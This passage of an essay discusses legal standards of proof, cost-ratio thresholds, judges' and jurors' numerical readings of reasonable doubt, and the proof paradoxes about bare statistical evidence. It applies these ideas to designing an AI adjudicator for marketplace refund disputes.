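Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, shows that error ratios can mislead even when used to compare whole legal systems. If the law deterred every harmful act and courts very occasionally punished someone by mistake, every finding of liability would be mistaken, so the ratio of correct to mistaken findings would be zero. If everyone committed harmful acts and courts picked people to punish at random, every finding would be correct and the ratio would be perfect, but nobody would prefer this system to the first.

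Even as a statement about costs, the number ten needs a defence. Ross describes a challenge by the philosopher Larry Laudan, who argued that courts underrate the harm done by guilty people they release. Using American crime figures, Laudan claimed that a person is much more likely to become the victim of a violent reoffender than to be falsely convicted, and at one point he suggested a threshold of around 65%. By the formula, that threshold implies that a false conviction is less than twice as bad as a false acquittal. Critics have attacked his statistics, and Ross doubts that prison deters or rehabilitates as much as the argument requires. But these replies dispute only the size of the costs, so they leave open the possibility that the threshold should be lower in a more dangerous society. Ross rejects that possibility because a conviction blames someone, so the evidence should be strong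 enough for the community to believe that the person is guilty.

### The numbers people attach to reasonable doubt

You can also estimate the relative harm of the two errors by asking people what threshold they use and running the formula backwards. A threshold of p implies that a false positive is p / (1 − p) times as bad as a false negative. In *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, Simon and Mahan (1971) compared judges' answers, collected by mail, with those of 69 people on jury duty in Illinois and 88 sociology students. The jurors and students answered after listening to a recording of a homicide trial and deliberating in groups.

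*Legal Standards By The Numbers* reports the 2007–2012 survey of judges and summarises several earlier results. Jack Weinstein, who later sentenced Charles Shonubi, polled the ten judges of his own district for a 1978 case. McCauliff surveyed 195 federal judges in 1982. Horowitz and Kirkpatrick (1996) ran an experiment with 480 adults eligible for jury service.

| Who answered | Number | Threshold for reasonable doubt | Implied cost ratio |
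|---|---|---|---|
| Judges, Simon and Mahan | 347 | mean 89% | about 8:1 |
| Jurors, Simon and Mahan | 69 | mean 79% | about 4:1 |
| Students, Simon and Mahan | 88 | mean 89% | about 8:1 |
| Federal judges, McCauliff | 195 | mean 90.3% | about 9:1 |
| Judges in one district, Weinstein | 10 | 76% to 95% | 3:1 to 19:1 |
| Mostly state judges, 2007–2012 | 124 | mean 90.1% | about 9:1 |
| Jury-eligible adults, Horowitz and Kirkpatrick | 480 | 61% | less than 2:1 |

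The averages for judges are close to the 0.9 that the formula gives for a nine-to-one cost ratio, but individual answers vary widely. The cost ratios implied by the lowest and highest answers among Weinstein's ten colleagues differ by a factor of six. In Simon and Mahan's survey, 31% of the judges gave a figure of 80% or lower, and another 31% said 100%. Contarino's claim in *Reasonable Doubt* (2021) that judges, unlike potential jurors, have a uniform understanding of the standard is therefore too strong.

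An answer of 100% is hard to take literally, since it would rule out a conviction whenever any doubt remained and imply that a false conviction is infinitely worse than a false acquittal. Some of these judges may have been describing how sure they feel when they convict, not the lowest probability at which they would convict. The figures are therefore unreliable for estimating the costs of error.

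Jurors' thresholds vary more than judges'. Eleven of Simon and Mahan's 69 jurors would have convicted at 50% or less, while 25 required 100%. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson's *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* cites earlier research that found a single person may accept anything from about 50% to over 90% as the meaning of "beyond reasonable doubt". Many American appeal courts have nevertheless told trial judges not to explain the phrase, which Newman finds astonishing.

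The gap was even larger for the civil standard. Half of the judges in Simon and Mahan's survey put a preponderance of the evidence at about 54% or lower, close to its legal meaning of more likely than not. The jurors' mean was 77%, almost the same as their 79% for reasonable doubt. Yet more than nine in ten judges had rejected using jurors' probability estimates to reach verdicts, partly because they thought jurors already understood the standards. *The Jury and the Risk of Nonpersuasion*, a comment on the survey, agrees with the judges' reading of the civil standard and warns that the disagreement may be a very serious defect in the system. If jurors applied the thresholds they reported, claimants whose claims were 60% or 70% likely to be true would lose cases they should win under the law. A designer who tells a language model to decide "on the balance of probabilities" shouldn't assume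 it will use a threshold of 0.5 either.

### When the threshold changes what people do

So far we have treated the 1,000 claims as fixed. Kaplow objects that the law exists largely to influence what people do before any dispute arises, so the threshold should depend on how they would respond to it. In his basic model, people commit an act if its benefit to them exceeds the penalty they expect. Some people have the opportunity to commit a harmful act, and others have the opportunity to commit only a harmless act that a court might mistake for a harmful one. A lower threshold raises the expected penalty for both groups, so it deters some harmful acts but also discourages some harmless ones that would have benefited society.

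The best threshold balances these two effects. It depends on how much a small change in the threshold alters each group's chance of a penalty, how many people in each group are close to changing their minds, and how much harm or benefit their acts produce. Almost none of this bears on the probability that a particular defendant is liable. Kaplow concludes that the best threshold may be far above or below 0.5. Weak evidence should be enough if harmful acts do extreme damage but are easy to deter, and there is little useful activity to chill. Courts should demand very strong evidence if the harm is small and hard to deter, and much useful activity is at risk.

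In the parcel example, when both kinds of error are equally costly, a threshold of 0.5 produces 230 errors, compared with 290 at 0.75. If the lower threshold became known and attracted 200 extra false claims, written so that the model gives them 0.6, the marketplace would refund them all and its errors would rise to 430. Just 60 such claims would cancel the lower threshold's advantage. They would also make the model less well calibrated, which the marketplace would have to detect by testing. A stricter threshold, however, gives sellers less reason to pay for tracked delivery, because they expect most doubtful claims to fail.

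A higher threshold can even increase the number of people whom courts wrongly hold liable. Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 honest sellers and wrongly rules against 5% of them, or 50 sellers. It raises the threshold, and the rate falls to 4%. If the lower risk attracts another 500 honest sellers, the marketplace now wrongly rules against 60. Kaplow describes a second way this can happen, when investigators look for a culprit after harm has occurred. A higher threshold deters less harm, which leads to more investigations and more chances to accuse the wrong person.

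Allen and Stein reply that nobody could gather the information that Kaplow's approach requires. Their example is trespass, which covers someone strolling across a field, a couple parking there for privacy and a company dumping waste that might be clean soil or poison. The harms and benefits differ so much that each category would need its own estimate. People would adjust their behaviour to exploit the thresholds, so officials would have to predict those reactions and keep revising the figures. Letting judges strike the balance case by case would make the law unpredictable, which itself discourages harmless conduct. Allen and Stein add that much of the balancing already happens in the rules that define negligence and crimes.

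Kaplow concedes that the evidence is hard to get, but argues that applying the ordinary civil standard properly would require much the same information. The difficulty of getting evidence is a convincing objection for a national legal system, but a weaker one for a marketplace, which deals with a narrow range of conduct and can count claims before and after it changes a threshold. Adaptation may be a bigger problem online, though, because people can share wording that works within hours. A sensible compromise is to start with the formula and then account for the effects on conduct that the marketplace can observe, such as a rise in doubtful claims.

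An AI agent deciding whether to act can often follow the formula more closely. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as whether to approve a drug, as more like a doctor's choice of treatment. The doctor weighs the benefit of treating someone who is ill against the harm of treating someone who isn't, and these are a and b in the formula. A doctor wouldn't operate whenever a disease was more than 50% likely, or follow a rule that ten sick patients should go untreated to spare one healthy patient an operation. An agent deciding whether to hold back a suspicious payment faces the same kind of choice, unless other people learn its threshold and change their behaviour.

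### One threshold or several

The formula allows a different threshold for every case, while courts apply the same criminal standard to the theft of a chocolate bar and to a war crime. Ross doubts that Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio can suit both. It may be better to let ten murderers go free than to execute one innocent person, but it is hard to believe that ten murderers should go free to spare someone a wrongful £100 fine.

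Higher stakes alone do not justify a different threshold. Wrongly refunding £1,000 is worse than wrongly refunding £10, but wrongly refusing a £1,000 refund is also worse than wrongly refusing a £10 one. If both costs grow a hundredfold, their ratio stays the same, and so does the threshold. Kaplow makes this point against the usual defence of the criminal standard, that the penalties are severe, because false acquittals are also worse when the crimes are severe. A marketplace that wants a stricter rule for expensive parcels therefore has to explain why the cost of one mistake grows faster than the cost of the other. A large retailer may absorb a £1,000 loss that would leave a buyer unable to pay the rent, but when someone sells a used laptop to a company, the seller may be the one who cannot absorb the loss.

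Different consequences are a good reason to set a different threshold. Suppose the marketplace also bans buyers for fraud, and considers a wrongful ban 19 times as bad as a failure to ban a cheat. The threshold for a ban is then a 0.95 probability of fraud. In the marketplace's lowest score band, 90 of the 100 claims are untrue, so it should refuse the refunds. But it can't ban those buyers on the score alone, because the probability that a claim is untrue is only 0.9, and the probability that the buyer lied is lower because some buyers will have made honest mistakes.

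Ross would allow thresholds to be raised but not lowered. He compares a country that cuts off a thief's hand with one that imposes a fine, and thinks judges in the first should demand stronger proof. But he would not accept weaker proof for a crime because offenders often repeat it. Otherwise, if murderers reoffended often and long sentences deterred them, the cost formula could require less proof for murder than for petty theft. He argues that a court that convicts someone tells the community to blame that person, whereas a court that acquits says only that the evidence was too weak and promises nothing about the future. His argument restricts which costs may enter the formula, and it fits a fraud ban better than a refund. Refusing a refund to an honest buyer takes money from someone who is owed it, so the marketplace can't treat that mistake as a mere failure to act.

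People seem to vary the standard of proof by crime anyway. Simon and Mahan asked judges and jurors how probable guilt must be to convict someone of each of 14 crimes. The judges' averages ranged only from 87% for petty larceny to 92% for murder, but the jurors' medians for the same two crimes were 75% and 95%. A formally uniform standard may hide variation that nobody has discussed.

Ross finds neither equality nor public confidence a decisive reason for a single threshold, since many countries already give serious crimes a jury and minor ones a single judge without losing the public's trust. Predictability is a stronger reason. If the threshold changes with every case, buyers and sellers can't tell what evidence to keep, and a losing party can't easily check whether the marketplace applied the right threshold. A small number of published categories, each with its own cost ratio, keeps most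 of this predictability. The categories should depend on facts that the parties can't easily manipulate. A lower threshold for parcels under £50, for instance, would encourage dishonest buyers to split their orders.

Tribe raised a deeper objection to numbers in court in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971). According to *Human Information Processing and Adjudication* (1980), he accepted numerical evidence to some extent but thought that building mathematics into fact-finding did more harm than good. One of his fears was that precise figures would lead jurors to see their role as "largely mechanical and automatic" and forget that they are there to humanise the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that thresholds can vary with the costs of error in each case, so nobody has to apply them mechanically, and that jurors who understand numbers need not feel intimidated by them.

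Simon and Mahan's experiment gives this answer some support. Before deliberating, 51% of the jurors who simply chose a verdict voted guilty, compared with 38% of those who first estimated a probability. The students showed a similar difference, 20% compared with 9%. Each group had only 32 to 44 people, so chance may explain part of the difference. If estimating a probability had any effect, it seems to have made people more cautious.

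The answer is less complete for software, because a cost ratio fixed in advance covers only the considerations its designer thought of. If a buyer writes that the missing parcel contained medicine, refusing a true claim may be far worse than usual, and a system that uses one ratio for all parcels won't account for this. A person has to be able to notice such a case and change the ratio, even though human review has its own cost.

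### Who may set the costs

Risinger, in *What Standards of Proof Imply We Want from Jurors*, objects that decision theory leaves the choice of values to whoever makes the decision. But judges and jurors are not free to decide for themselves how bad each mistake is. Handing the decision to a program does not remove the problem, because its verdict then reflects its programmers' values, whether they intended it or not. Risinger takes this as a reason to keep contested value judgments away from machines. The objection is also compatible with using the formula, as long as people with the authority to choose the ratio do so openly and the adjudicator only applies it.

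A marketplace has to choose its threshold carefully because it has an interest in the disputes it decides. Suppose disappointed buyers are likely to leave but sellers have nowhere else to go, so the marketplace loses four times as much from a wrong refusal as from a wrong refund. Its own cost ratio is 1:4, which gives a threshold of 0.2, and it grants 300 untrue claims at the sellers' expense. The calculation is correct, but an adjudicator has to count the buyer's and the seller's losses instead of its own. If the two deserve equal weight, as in an ordinary civil case, the threshold should be 0.5. Engineers can cause the same problem unintentionally by tuning the threshold to maximise sales or the number of returning customers.

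Ross distinguishes a top-down system, which tells adjudicators what standard to use, from a bottom-up one, in which each judge or jury decides what the case requires. He says algorithms could make standards tailored to each case practical for the first time. But an AI adjudicator that tailored its standards would be deciding how bad each kind of error is thousands of times a day, and people would have little chance to object. The top-down approach is safer. The marketplace should consult both buyers and sellers, then publish the threshold, the ratio behind it and the reasons. A buyer can dispute the statement "We treat a wrong refund as three times as bad as a wrong refusal" more easily than a bare cut-off of 0.75, which looks like a technical setting.

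## Decide whether a high probability is enough

Once a marketplace has chosen a threshold, it could rule for the buyer whenever the probability of the claim is above it. Courts often refuse to reason this way when the probability comes only from bare statistical evidence, which gives the frequency of something in a group the person belongs to. A designer has to decide whether that refusal is a bias to avoid or a sign that proof requires more than a high probability.

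### Three invented cases and a real one

Tribe described the Blue Bus case in 1971. A bus runs over Mrs. Brown, who is colour-blind, and nobody else sees it. The Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the buses in town, and Red Bus owns the rest. If Mrs. Brown sues the Blue Bus Company, the probability that she has the right company is 0.8, well above the 0.5 she needs in a dispute about money. Yet many people think she should not win on the ownership figures alone.

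Gatecrasher comes from Cohen, who also set out the conjunction paradox. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. The organisers issued no paper tickets, so nobody can prove that they paid. The organisers sue one spectator, and the probability that this person got in without paying is 0.501. That is just enough to win the case, but the organisers could use the same evidence to win against every spectator, including the 499 who paid.

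In Prisoners, a case from Charles Nesson (1979), 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard, and nobody can tell which prisoner took no part. Each prisoner has a 0.99 probability of guilt, which is higher than the usual estimates of what proof beyond reasonable doubt requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many people still think a court should not convict any of them on that figure alone.

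Blue Bus is modelled on a real case. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001) describes how Betty Smith was driving into Winthrop, Massachusetts, at about one in the morning on January 6, 1941, when a bus crowded her off the road and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as "a great, big, long wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a licence to run buses on that route. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 on a half-hour trip along the street where she crashed. The trial judge would not let the jury consider her claim, and the state's highest court agreed in *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). The court accepted that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favor" her account, but held that this was not enough because a private or chartered bus could have used the street.

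But Smith had more evidence than the company's market share. One of the company's buses was scheduled to be near the right place at about the right time. Her case therefore supports a rule against bare statistics less than its fame suggests, and a reader could easily conclude that the court got it wrong.

### The same probability, a different verdict

The psychologist Gary Wells tested these reactions in 1992. *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) summarises his result. Some people received evidence that there was an 80% chance the defendant had committed the act. Others received evidence from an 80% reliable source that the defendant had committed it. The two groups gave about the same probability of guilt but reacted differently when judging the defendant.

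People can therefore accept the 80% and still think that it does not justify a verdict, so they do not reject bare statistics simply because they misunderstand percentages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites several later studies that also found resistance to bare statistics, some of them outside legal settings. But Fratantonio's *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* cites research that found this resistance to be weaker when the probability of a mistake is very low.

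None of this shows whether people are right to react this way. Philosophers who think they are right have to identify something that acceptable evidence has and bare statistics lack. Two kinds of evidence are good tests of their proposals.

### Two tests: an eyewitness and a DNA match

Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* compares two prison cases. In one, an eyewitness who is right 85% of the time identifies the one prisoner who attacked a guard. In the other, 95 of the 100 prisoners in a yard joined an attack. It seems acceptable to rely on the witness but not on the 95%, although the 95% makes guilt more probable. A criminal court might hesitate over the witness too, since 85% is below most estimates of the threshold for proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Scots law does not allow a conviction on a single eyewitness's word. The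 contrast is clearer in Fratantonio's version of a civil case, in which the Blue Bus company should lose if a 70% reliable witness reports seeing a blue bus, but not merely because it owns 90% of the buses.

The second test is a DNA match from a database search, known as a cold hit. Police recover DNA from the scene of an old crime, search a database and find one matching person, against whom they have no other evidence. An expert testifies that an unrelated person would have a one in ten million chance of matching. Some American appeal courts accept such evidence. In *Missouri v. Abdelmalik* (2008), for example, the court said that a match could support a guilty verdict when the chance of another source was one in a quintillion and the location, quantity and type of the DNA were inconsistent with casual contact.

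One in ten million is the probability that an innocent person would match, but the court needs the probability that a matching person is innocent. Confusing the two is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and Ross words his examples of expert testimony in a way that invites it. If ten million other people could have left the DNA, about one of them should match by chance, so the match alone gives only about a 0.5 probability that the police have the right person. If just 100,000 others could have left it, the probability is about 0.99. If the figure were one in a quintillion, coincidence would hardly matter, and the main remaining risks would be a laboratory error or an innocent reason for the DNA to be there.

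### Evidence that depends on what happened

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that evidence must have a causal connection to the disputed claim. Seeing a blue bus go past causes a reliable witness to say that the bus was blue, and DNA is at a crime scene because someone left it there. The company's share of the town's buses has no such connection to this accident.

The witness and the DNA match both pass Thomson's test if they are correct. But if the match is a coincidence, someone else left the sample, and it has no causal link to the accused. A court cannot establish that link without first deciding who left the DNA, which is what it is trying to find out. Fratantonio sees a similar problem in several of these theories, because courts cannot apply their rules.

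David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher instead ask what would have happened if the claim had been false. A belief is sensitive if the person would not have held it had it been false. If a red bus had hit Brown, a good witness would probably not have said that it was blue, but Blue Bus would still have owned 80% of the buses, so the 85% witness passes this test and the market share does not. The DNA match also passes, because the accused would almost certainly not have matched if someone else had left the sample. In *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, Enoch and Spectre count this as an advantage over rival theories, which have trouble explaining why courts are more favourable to cold hits.

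Sensitivity can't be a general requirement for good evidence, though. In an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa, a man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute and believes that it has reached the basement. He would believe this even if the bag had snagged on the way, yet he seems to know where it is. Enoch and Spectre accept such examples, because they use sensitivity only to explain why people distrust statistics in the central cases. They argue that a court should not give up any accuracy just to make its beliefs meet philosophers' standards.

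Their justification for excluding statistics is that people need an incentive to obey the law. Suppose a spectator knows that the rodeo can use the 0.501 figure to win a lawsuit against anyone in the audience. Paying for a seat doesn't protect him from being sued, so the law gives him no incentive to pay. It gives him one only if the evidence against him depends on whether he paid.

Ross doubts that this matters much in practice, because rare accidents that nobody can trace are unlikely to change how bus companies operate. If the point about incentives is purely theoretical, it isn't clear why a court should care. The objection is weaker for a marketplace, where disputes are routine. Suppose the marketplace knew only that 610 of the 1,000 parcel claims were true, and refunded every buyer for that reason. Buyers and sellers would soon notice that refunds didn't depend on whether the seller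 had sent the parcel or whether it had arrived.

A related argument uses likelihood ratios. A witness who is right 85% of the time about either colour is about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as likely to say "blue" when the bus is blue as when it is the other colour. For the DNA match, the ratio is about ten million. Cheng and Sullivan argue that the ratio for bare statistics is one, because the same figures would be available whatever the defendant had done. If so, the ownership figures are worthless as evidence.

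Christian Dahlman replies that, under plausible assumptions, the ratio is well above one. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose Brown at first knows only that one of the two companies owns 80% of the buses. Either company is equally likely to be the larger one, so the probability that a Blue bus hit her is 0.5. If all buses are equally likely to cause accidents, the larger company causes 80% of them. So if a Blue bus hit her, the probability that Blue is the larger company is 0.8, and if a Red bus hit her, it is 0.2. Learning that Blue is the larger company therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises the probability that a Blue bus hit her from 0.5 to 0.8. The ownership figures are evidence about the accident even though the accident had no effect on who owned the buses.

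Ignoring these figures can also lead a court to trust a witness too much. If Blue Bus owned only 10% of the buses, and a witness who is right 85% of the time said that the bus was blue, the testimony would raise the probability that it was blue from 0.1 to only 0.39, so the bus would still more likely be red.

### Errors that would need an explanation

The philosopher Martin Smith explains the difference by whether an error would need a special explanation, rather than by what the evidence depends on. If a witness says the bus was blue but it was red, there must be some explanation, such as that she lied or misremembered. If the evidence is that Blue Bus owns most of the buses, but a red one caused the accident, no such explanation is needed; according to a post on Oxford University Press's blog, "you took a gamble and you lost". Smith thinks courts should rely only on evidence of the first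 kind.

When several honest witnesses are mistaken and a careful court convicts an innocent person, Smith can still say that the court had good grounds, because the witnesses' error would need an explanation. This is a clear advantage over theories that require knowledge or sensitivity, since a false belief can't meet either requirement.

But the 85% figure already accounts for the ways witnesses go wrong, which Fratantonio points out researchers have documented thoroughly. Once a court knows that 15 in 100 witnesses are mistaken, it is hard to see why one more mistake needs a special explanation when a red bus does not. The DNA match is also a problem for the theory. A coincidental match needs no more explanation than a lottery win, and Smith puts cold hits in the same category as bare statistics. A court that followed him would have to acquit even if the chance of a coincidence was one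 in a quintillion.

Georgi Gardiner argues that evidence must rule out every relevant alternative, meaning every way the claim could be false that a court cannot properly ignore. A stricter standard of proof makes more alternatives relevant. The ownership figures don't rule out that a red bus was responsible, so they fail even the civil standard.

But the witness's statement also leaves open that she is lying or has misremembered, and these are among the most common errors in testimony. Fratantonio considers the reply that the evidence is the fact that the bus was blue, not just that the witness said so. That would rule out a red bus, but it would leave the other side with nothing to cross-examine the witness about. On Gardiner's theory, whether a DNA match is enough for a verdict depends on whether a coincidental match is a relevant alternative. She deliberately leaves open what makes an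 alternative relevant and allows that probability might. If a one-in-a-quintillion coincidence is irrelevant because it is so improbable, her theory begins to look like probabilism.

### Knowledge, and why a court should want it

Many philosophers think you cannot know from the odds alone that your lottery ticket has lost, even if there are ten million tickets. Yet you may know that you have a meeting this afternoon, although meetings get cancelled more often than once in ten million. If a verdict requires knowledge, this could explain why a 0.99 probability of guilt is not enough to convict a prisoner.

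Sarah Moss has extended the idea to civil cases, where a claimant needs only a probability above 0.5. She thinks that a probabilistic belief can be knowledge, so a court could know that Blue Bus is probably liable without knowing that it is liable. On her account, a civil verdict requires knowledge that the defendant is probably liable, while a conviction requires knowledge of guilt, or at least knowledge that guilt is extremely likely.

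A witness who is 85% reliable could plausibly give a court the knowledge it needs for a civil verdict. The DNA match is a harder case, because a random match is like a winning lottery ticket, and on the usual view you can't know that a ticket will lose, however long the odds. Moss could say the court at least knows that guilt is extremely likely, but then she would have to explain why it doesn't know the same about a prisoner in the yard.

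In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, Enoch, Fisher and Spectre ask why a court should care about knowledge at all. They ask readers to imagine designing the legal system their children will live under, and to consider how many extra false convictions they would accept so that more of the court's findings count as knowledge. They think the answer is none, and they call the opposite view "knowledge fetishism". A rule that requires knowledge might make verdicts more accurate, but then accuracy would be the reason to adopt it. This is a strong objection to any theory that treats knowledge as valuable in itself. It also applies to Smith's and Gardiner's requirements, unless Smith and Gardiner can show that courts gain something else from adopting them.

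### Fairness to the person in the group

Other writers start from what a court owes the people it judges. David Wasserman argues that judging a spectator by the rest of the audience ignores his capacity to behave differently. Alexander Nunn objects to a procedure that would be sure to punish innocent people if a court applied it consistently, for example if the rodeo sued all 1,000 spectators. Bolinger adds that relying on group statistics creates new risks for everyone in the group, including people who did nothing to attract suspicion. A court may therefore need a higher probability before it closes the case, and it also needs one that further evidence is unlikely to change.

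These reasons at least partly support the witness and the DNA match, because both pick out one person by what that person apparently did or left behind. But they explain Gatecrasher and Prisoners much better than Blue Bus. A bus company chose how many buses to run, and it is hard to see how using that number fails to respect the company's individuality. Holding the company liable in a hundred separate accidents also would not guarantee a mistake, even if one were very likely.

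The line between individual and group evidence is also less clear than it looks. A court trusts a witness because of how often people like her are right in similar conditions, so her evidence depends on a group too. Enoch and Spectre start from examples of statistical evidence and don't define it.

### Whether philosophy of knowledge can settle the matter

Fratantonio doubts that any theory based purely on the quality of the evidence can succeed. It would have to explain why a witness's testimony is enough when bare statistics are not, fit the purposes of a trial, and give courts a rule they can apply. In one of her examples, Hally testifies that she saw a blue bus, and neither she nor the court knows that she is prone to colour hallucinations. Duncan Pritchard's theory, which requires that the verdict could not easily have been wrong, implies that the court should not rely on her testimony,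 but the court has no way to discover that it should not.

Letting judges rely on their own sense of which errors could easily happen would be worse, because the strength of a witness's evidence shouldn't depend on what the judge has recently watched. For example, another witness, Mario, could give the same evidence to a judge who has just seen a film with an Italian villain and can't shake the thought that Mario might be lying.

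Fratantonio argues that philosophers have treated verdicts too much like beliefs. A belief may be rational or irrational, but a verdict can also be just or unjust, and trials have other aims, such as fairness, speed, low cost and letting people take part. She suggests that the reasons for accepting testimony may be partly social, but she does not say which of these reasons would justify preferring a 70% witness to a 90% statistic. She also assumes from the start that this preference is correct. Someone who finds all the explanations for it unconvincing could instead conclude that courts should trust statistics more, or witnesses less.

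### The case for using the statistics

Revisionists draw that conclusion, at least about statistics. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) argues that statistics alone should be enough for both convictions and civil verdicts. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan defend probabilism more generally and suggest that our reactions to such artificial cases may not apply to realistic ones.

Their best argument is accuracy. Suppose a hundred victims like Brown each sue Blue Bus. If the court always finds for the victim, it will be wrong about 20 times. If it always dismisses the claim, it will be wrong about 80 times, and each of those mistakes leaves an injured person without compensation. Likewise, a marketplace that knew only that most parcel claims were true would make fewer mistakes by refunding every buyer than by refusing them all.

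Besides accuracy, it matters that the errors always fall on the same party. If victims always sue the larger company, Blue Bus pays for all hundred accidents, including the 20 that Red Bus caused, and Red Bus has less reason to train its drivers. *A Ride on the Blue Bus* traces much of the puzzle to the law's all-or-nothing verdicts. If Blue Bus instead paid 80% of each victim's loss, it would pay the right total, though no single payment would be correct. Scaling the penalty to the probability makes less sense in criminal law, where few people would impose seven years of a ten-year sentence on someone who is 70% likely to be guilty.

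*Legal proof and statistical conjunctions* (Ross, 2020) combines statistics to put more pressure on the usual view. Blue Bus runs 75% of the buses on the route. The bus responsible left tyre marks that match 90% of Blue buses and 5% of Red ones, and it lost a hubcap of a type found on 96% of Blue buses and 2% of Red ones. If the tyres and hubcaps are independent, the odds that it was a Blue bus are 3 × 18 × 48, or about 2,600 to 1. It would be very hard to tell the victim that she had proved nothing, even though all her evidence is statistical.

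Ross seems wrong to think that sensitivity can't explain why this case is different. Ross's reason is that the same evidence would point to Blue Bus even if a Red bus had caused the accident. But only one Red bus in 20 would have left those marks, and only one in 50 would have lost that hubcap, so different evidence would very probably have turned up. The example shows that evidence isn't bad merely because its strength is expressed as a percentage. It also supports distinguishing a trace left by the event itself, such as a DNA match, from a base rate, which would have been the same whatever happened.

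Base rates alone may still be enough when they are extreme. In Ross's Monopoly Bus case, a bus leaves someone unable to work, and all but one in 10,000 buses in the area belong to the Monopoly Bus Company. Ross is not reluctant to make the company pay, and Betty Smith's claim against Rapid Transit looks similar.

British courts faced a related problem when workers became ill after several employers had negligently exposed them to asbestos. Nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused the disease, so the courts allowed statistics about exposure to establish liability. Ross defends this result partly because all the employers had been negligent, so even an employer who paid for an illness it hadn't caused was at fault. This reasoning is harder to apply to parcels, because a seller who sent the parcel and kept the receipt has done nothing wrong.

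Revisionism is less convincing in criminal cases. Convicting all 100 prisoners would punish one innocent person along with 99 guilty ones, a lower error rate than a 0.95 threshold allows. But the court would be blaming each prisoner personally for a killing while knowing that one of its verdicts was false. Ross thinks criminal and civil proof have different justifications, and that the criminal standard must be especially strict. A designer can therefore accept statistics for refunds without accepting them for punishments.

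### What each view requires of an adjudicator

Probabilists would require only calibration and a suitable threshold, whether the adjudicator is a judge or a program. The adjudicator must still treat a witness who is right 85% of the time as 85% reliable, and combine her evidence with the base rate.

Thomson, Enoch and his colleagues, and the defenders of likelihood ratios would also want evidence that depends on what happened in this case. In a parcel dispute, a delivery scan or a photograph of the doorstep would qualify, since either would probably have been different if the parcel had gone missing. The share of earlier claims that were true would not qualify, because it would be the same either way. An adjudicator can check this by asking how likely each piece of evidence would be if the claim were false.

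Smith and Gardiner would require reasons as well as a score. An adjudicator following Gardiner would list the realistic ways in which the claim could be false, such as a neighbour having taken the parcel in, and say which evidence rules out each one. One following Smith would check that a wrong verdict would need some explanation beyond bad luck. Moss requires knowledge, which is harder to build into a procedure because even a human judge can't always tell whether a belief amounts to knowledge, and an appeal panel would have trouble checking it.

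People who focus on fairness and incentives would look at the rule as a whole and ask whether behaving honestly improves a person's chances of winning, whether the same people bear the errors every time, and whether refusing to use statistics would leave someone with a good claim but no way to prove it.

A marketplace can use different theories for different decisions. Lazic observes that the choice of a legal standard is a matter of policy that probability theory does not settle. A designer can therefore add a requirement beyond a high probability and still use calibrated probabilities. For refunds, it makes sense to require some evidence about the particular parcel whenever either side could reasonably have obtained it, and to rely on base rates only when neither could. The marketplace should not ban anyone for fraud on a base rate alone, however high, because a ban accuses a particular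 person of lying. To apply such a rule to an AI system, the designer has to know whether a model's score reflects evidence about the case or only a base rate.

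## Test whether a model's score is evidence about this case

Models trained on the same past disputes can rely on very different information. One may score a refund claim by the buyer's postcode, and another by the courier's scan of the parcel. So although a trained model derives every score from past cases, a verdict based on a score doesn't necessarily rest on bare statistics. The objection to convicting a prisoner because 99 of the 100 people in the yard are guilty therefore may not apply to every automated refund.

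### An argument against deciding by score alone

Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, argues against allocating benefits and burdens on purely statistical predictions. Holm thinks a decision-maker should grant a benefit only if the evidence justifies believing that this person has the property that makes someone deserve it. To grant a refund for a missing parcel, for example, the decision-maker needs evidence that justifies believing this buyer's parcel is missing. Purely statistical evidence doesn't justify such a belief, according to most of the theories of knowledge and evidence that philosophers have applied to the proof paradoxes.

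Holm applies this to algorithms because a calibrated score gives only the frequency of the property in a group of similar people. On this view, a high score is equivalent to assigning a prisoner a 99% probability of guilt for having been in the yard.

The requirement of belief comes from Lara Buchak's account of blame. If you are 60% sure that Jane stole your bike, you don't blame her 60% as much as you would blame a known thief. You first decide whether she did it and, if you believe she did, blame her according to how bad the theft was. Holm thinks loans work the same way. Suppose a bank lends to people with full-time jobs, loses the file that shows who has one, and turns to an algorithm that predicts this with 95% accuracy. Whether an applicant deserves the loan still depends on having a job, not on resembling people who have one.

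That seems right, but it doesn't settle how sure the bank has to be. Requiring belief is even less convincing in two of Holm's other cases, where the decision is whether to investigate. In one, a county uses public records to score calls about child mistreatment. A girl called Hannah scores 3 out of 10, so nobody visits her. In the other, an algorithm checks photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for a disease that can cause blindness. A patient called Harry scores 2 out of 10, and the clinic tells him to come back in a year.

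A social worker doesn't need to believe that Hannah is being mistreated before visiting, because the visit is how the county finds out. Much of what is disturbing about her case comes from the threshold, which Holm assumes the county has set to maximise accuracy. If missing a mistreated child is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, the threshold should be 0.1, which is low enough for Hannah to get a visit.

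Holm concedes that other values can outweigh the objection to statistical evidence. The argument would seem to rule out automated eye screening, a conclusion Holm finds "hard to accept".

### A score can depend on what happened

A simpler reason to accept the eye screening is that the photograph shows Harry's own retina. If he had the disease, the photograph would probably look different, and so would his score. Hannah's public records might be the same whether or not anyone was mistreating her.

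Both scores could be perfectly calibrated, because calibration doesn't depend on what kind of information produced a score. An eyewitness's reliability is also a frequency in a group, yet Holm treats eyewitness testimony as acceptable. So a score isn't bare statistical evidence merely because it places someone in a group.

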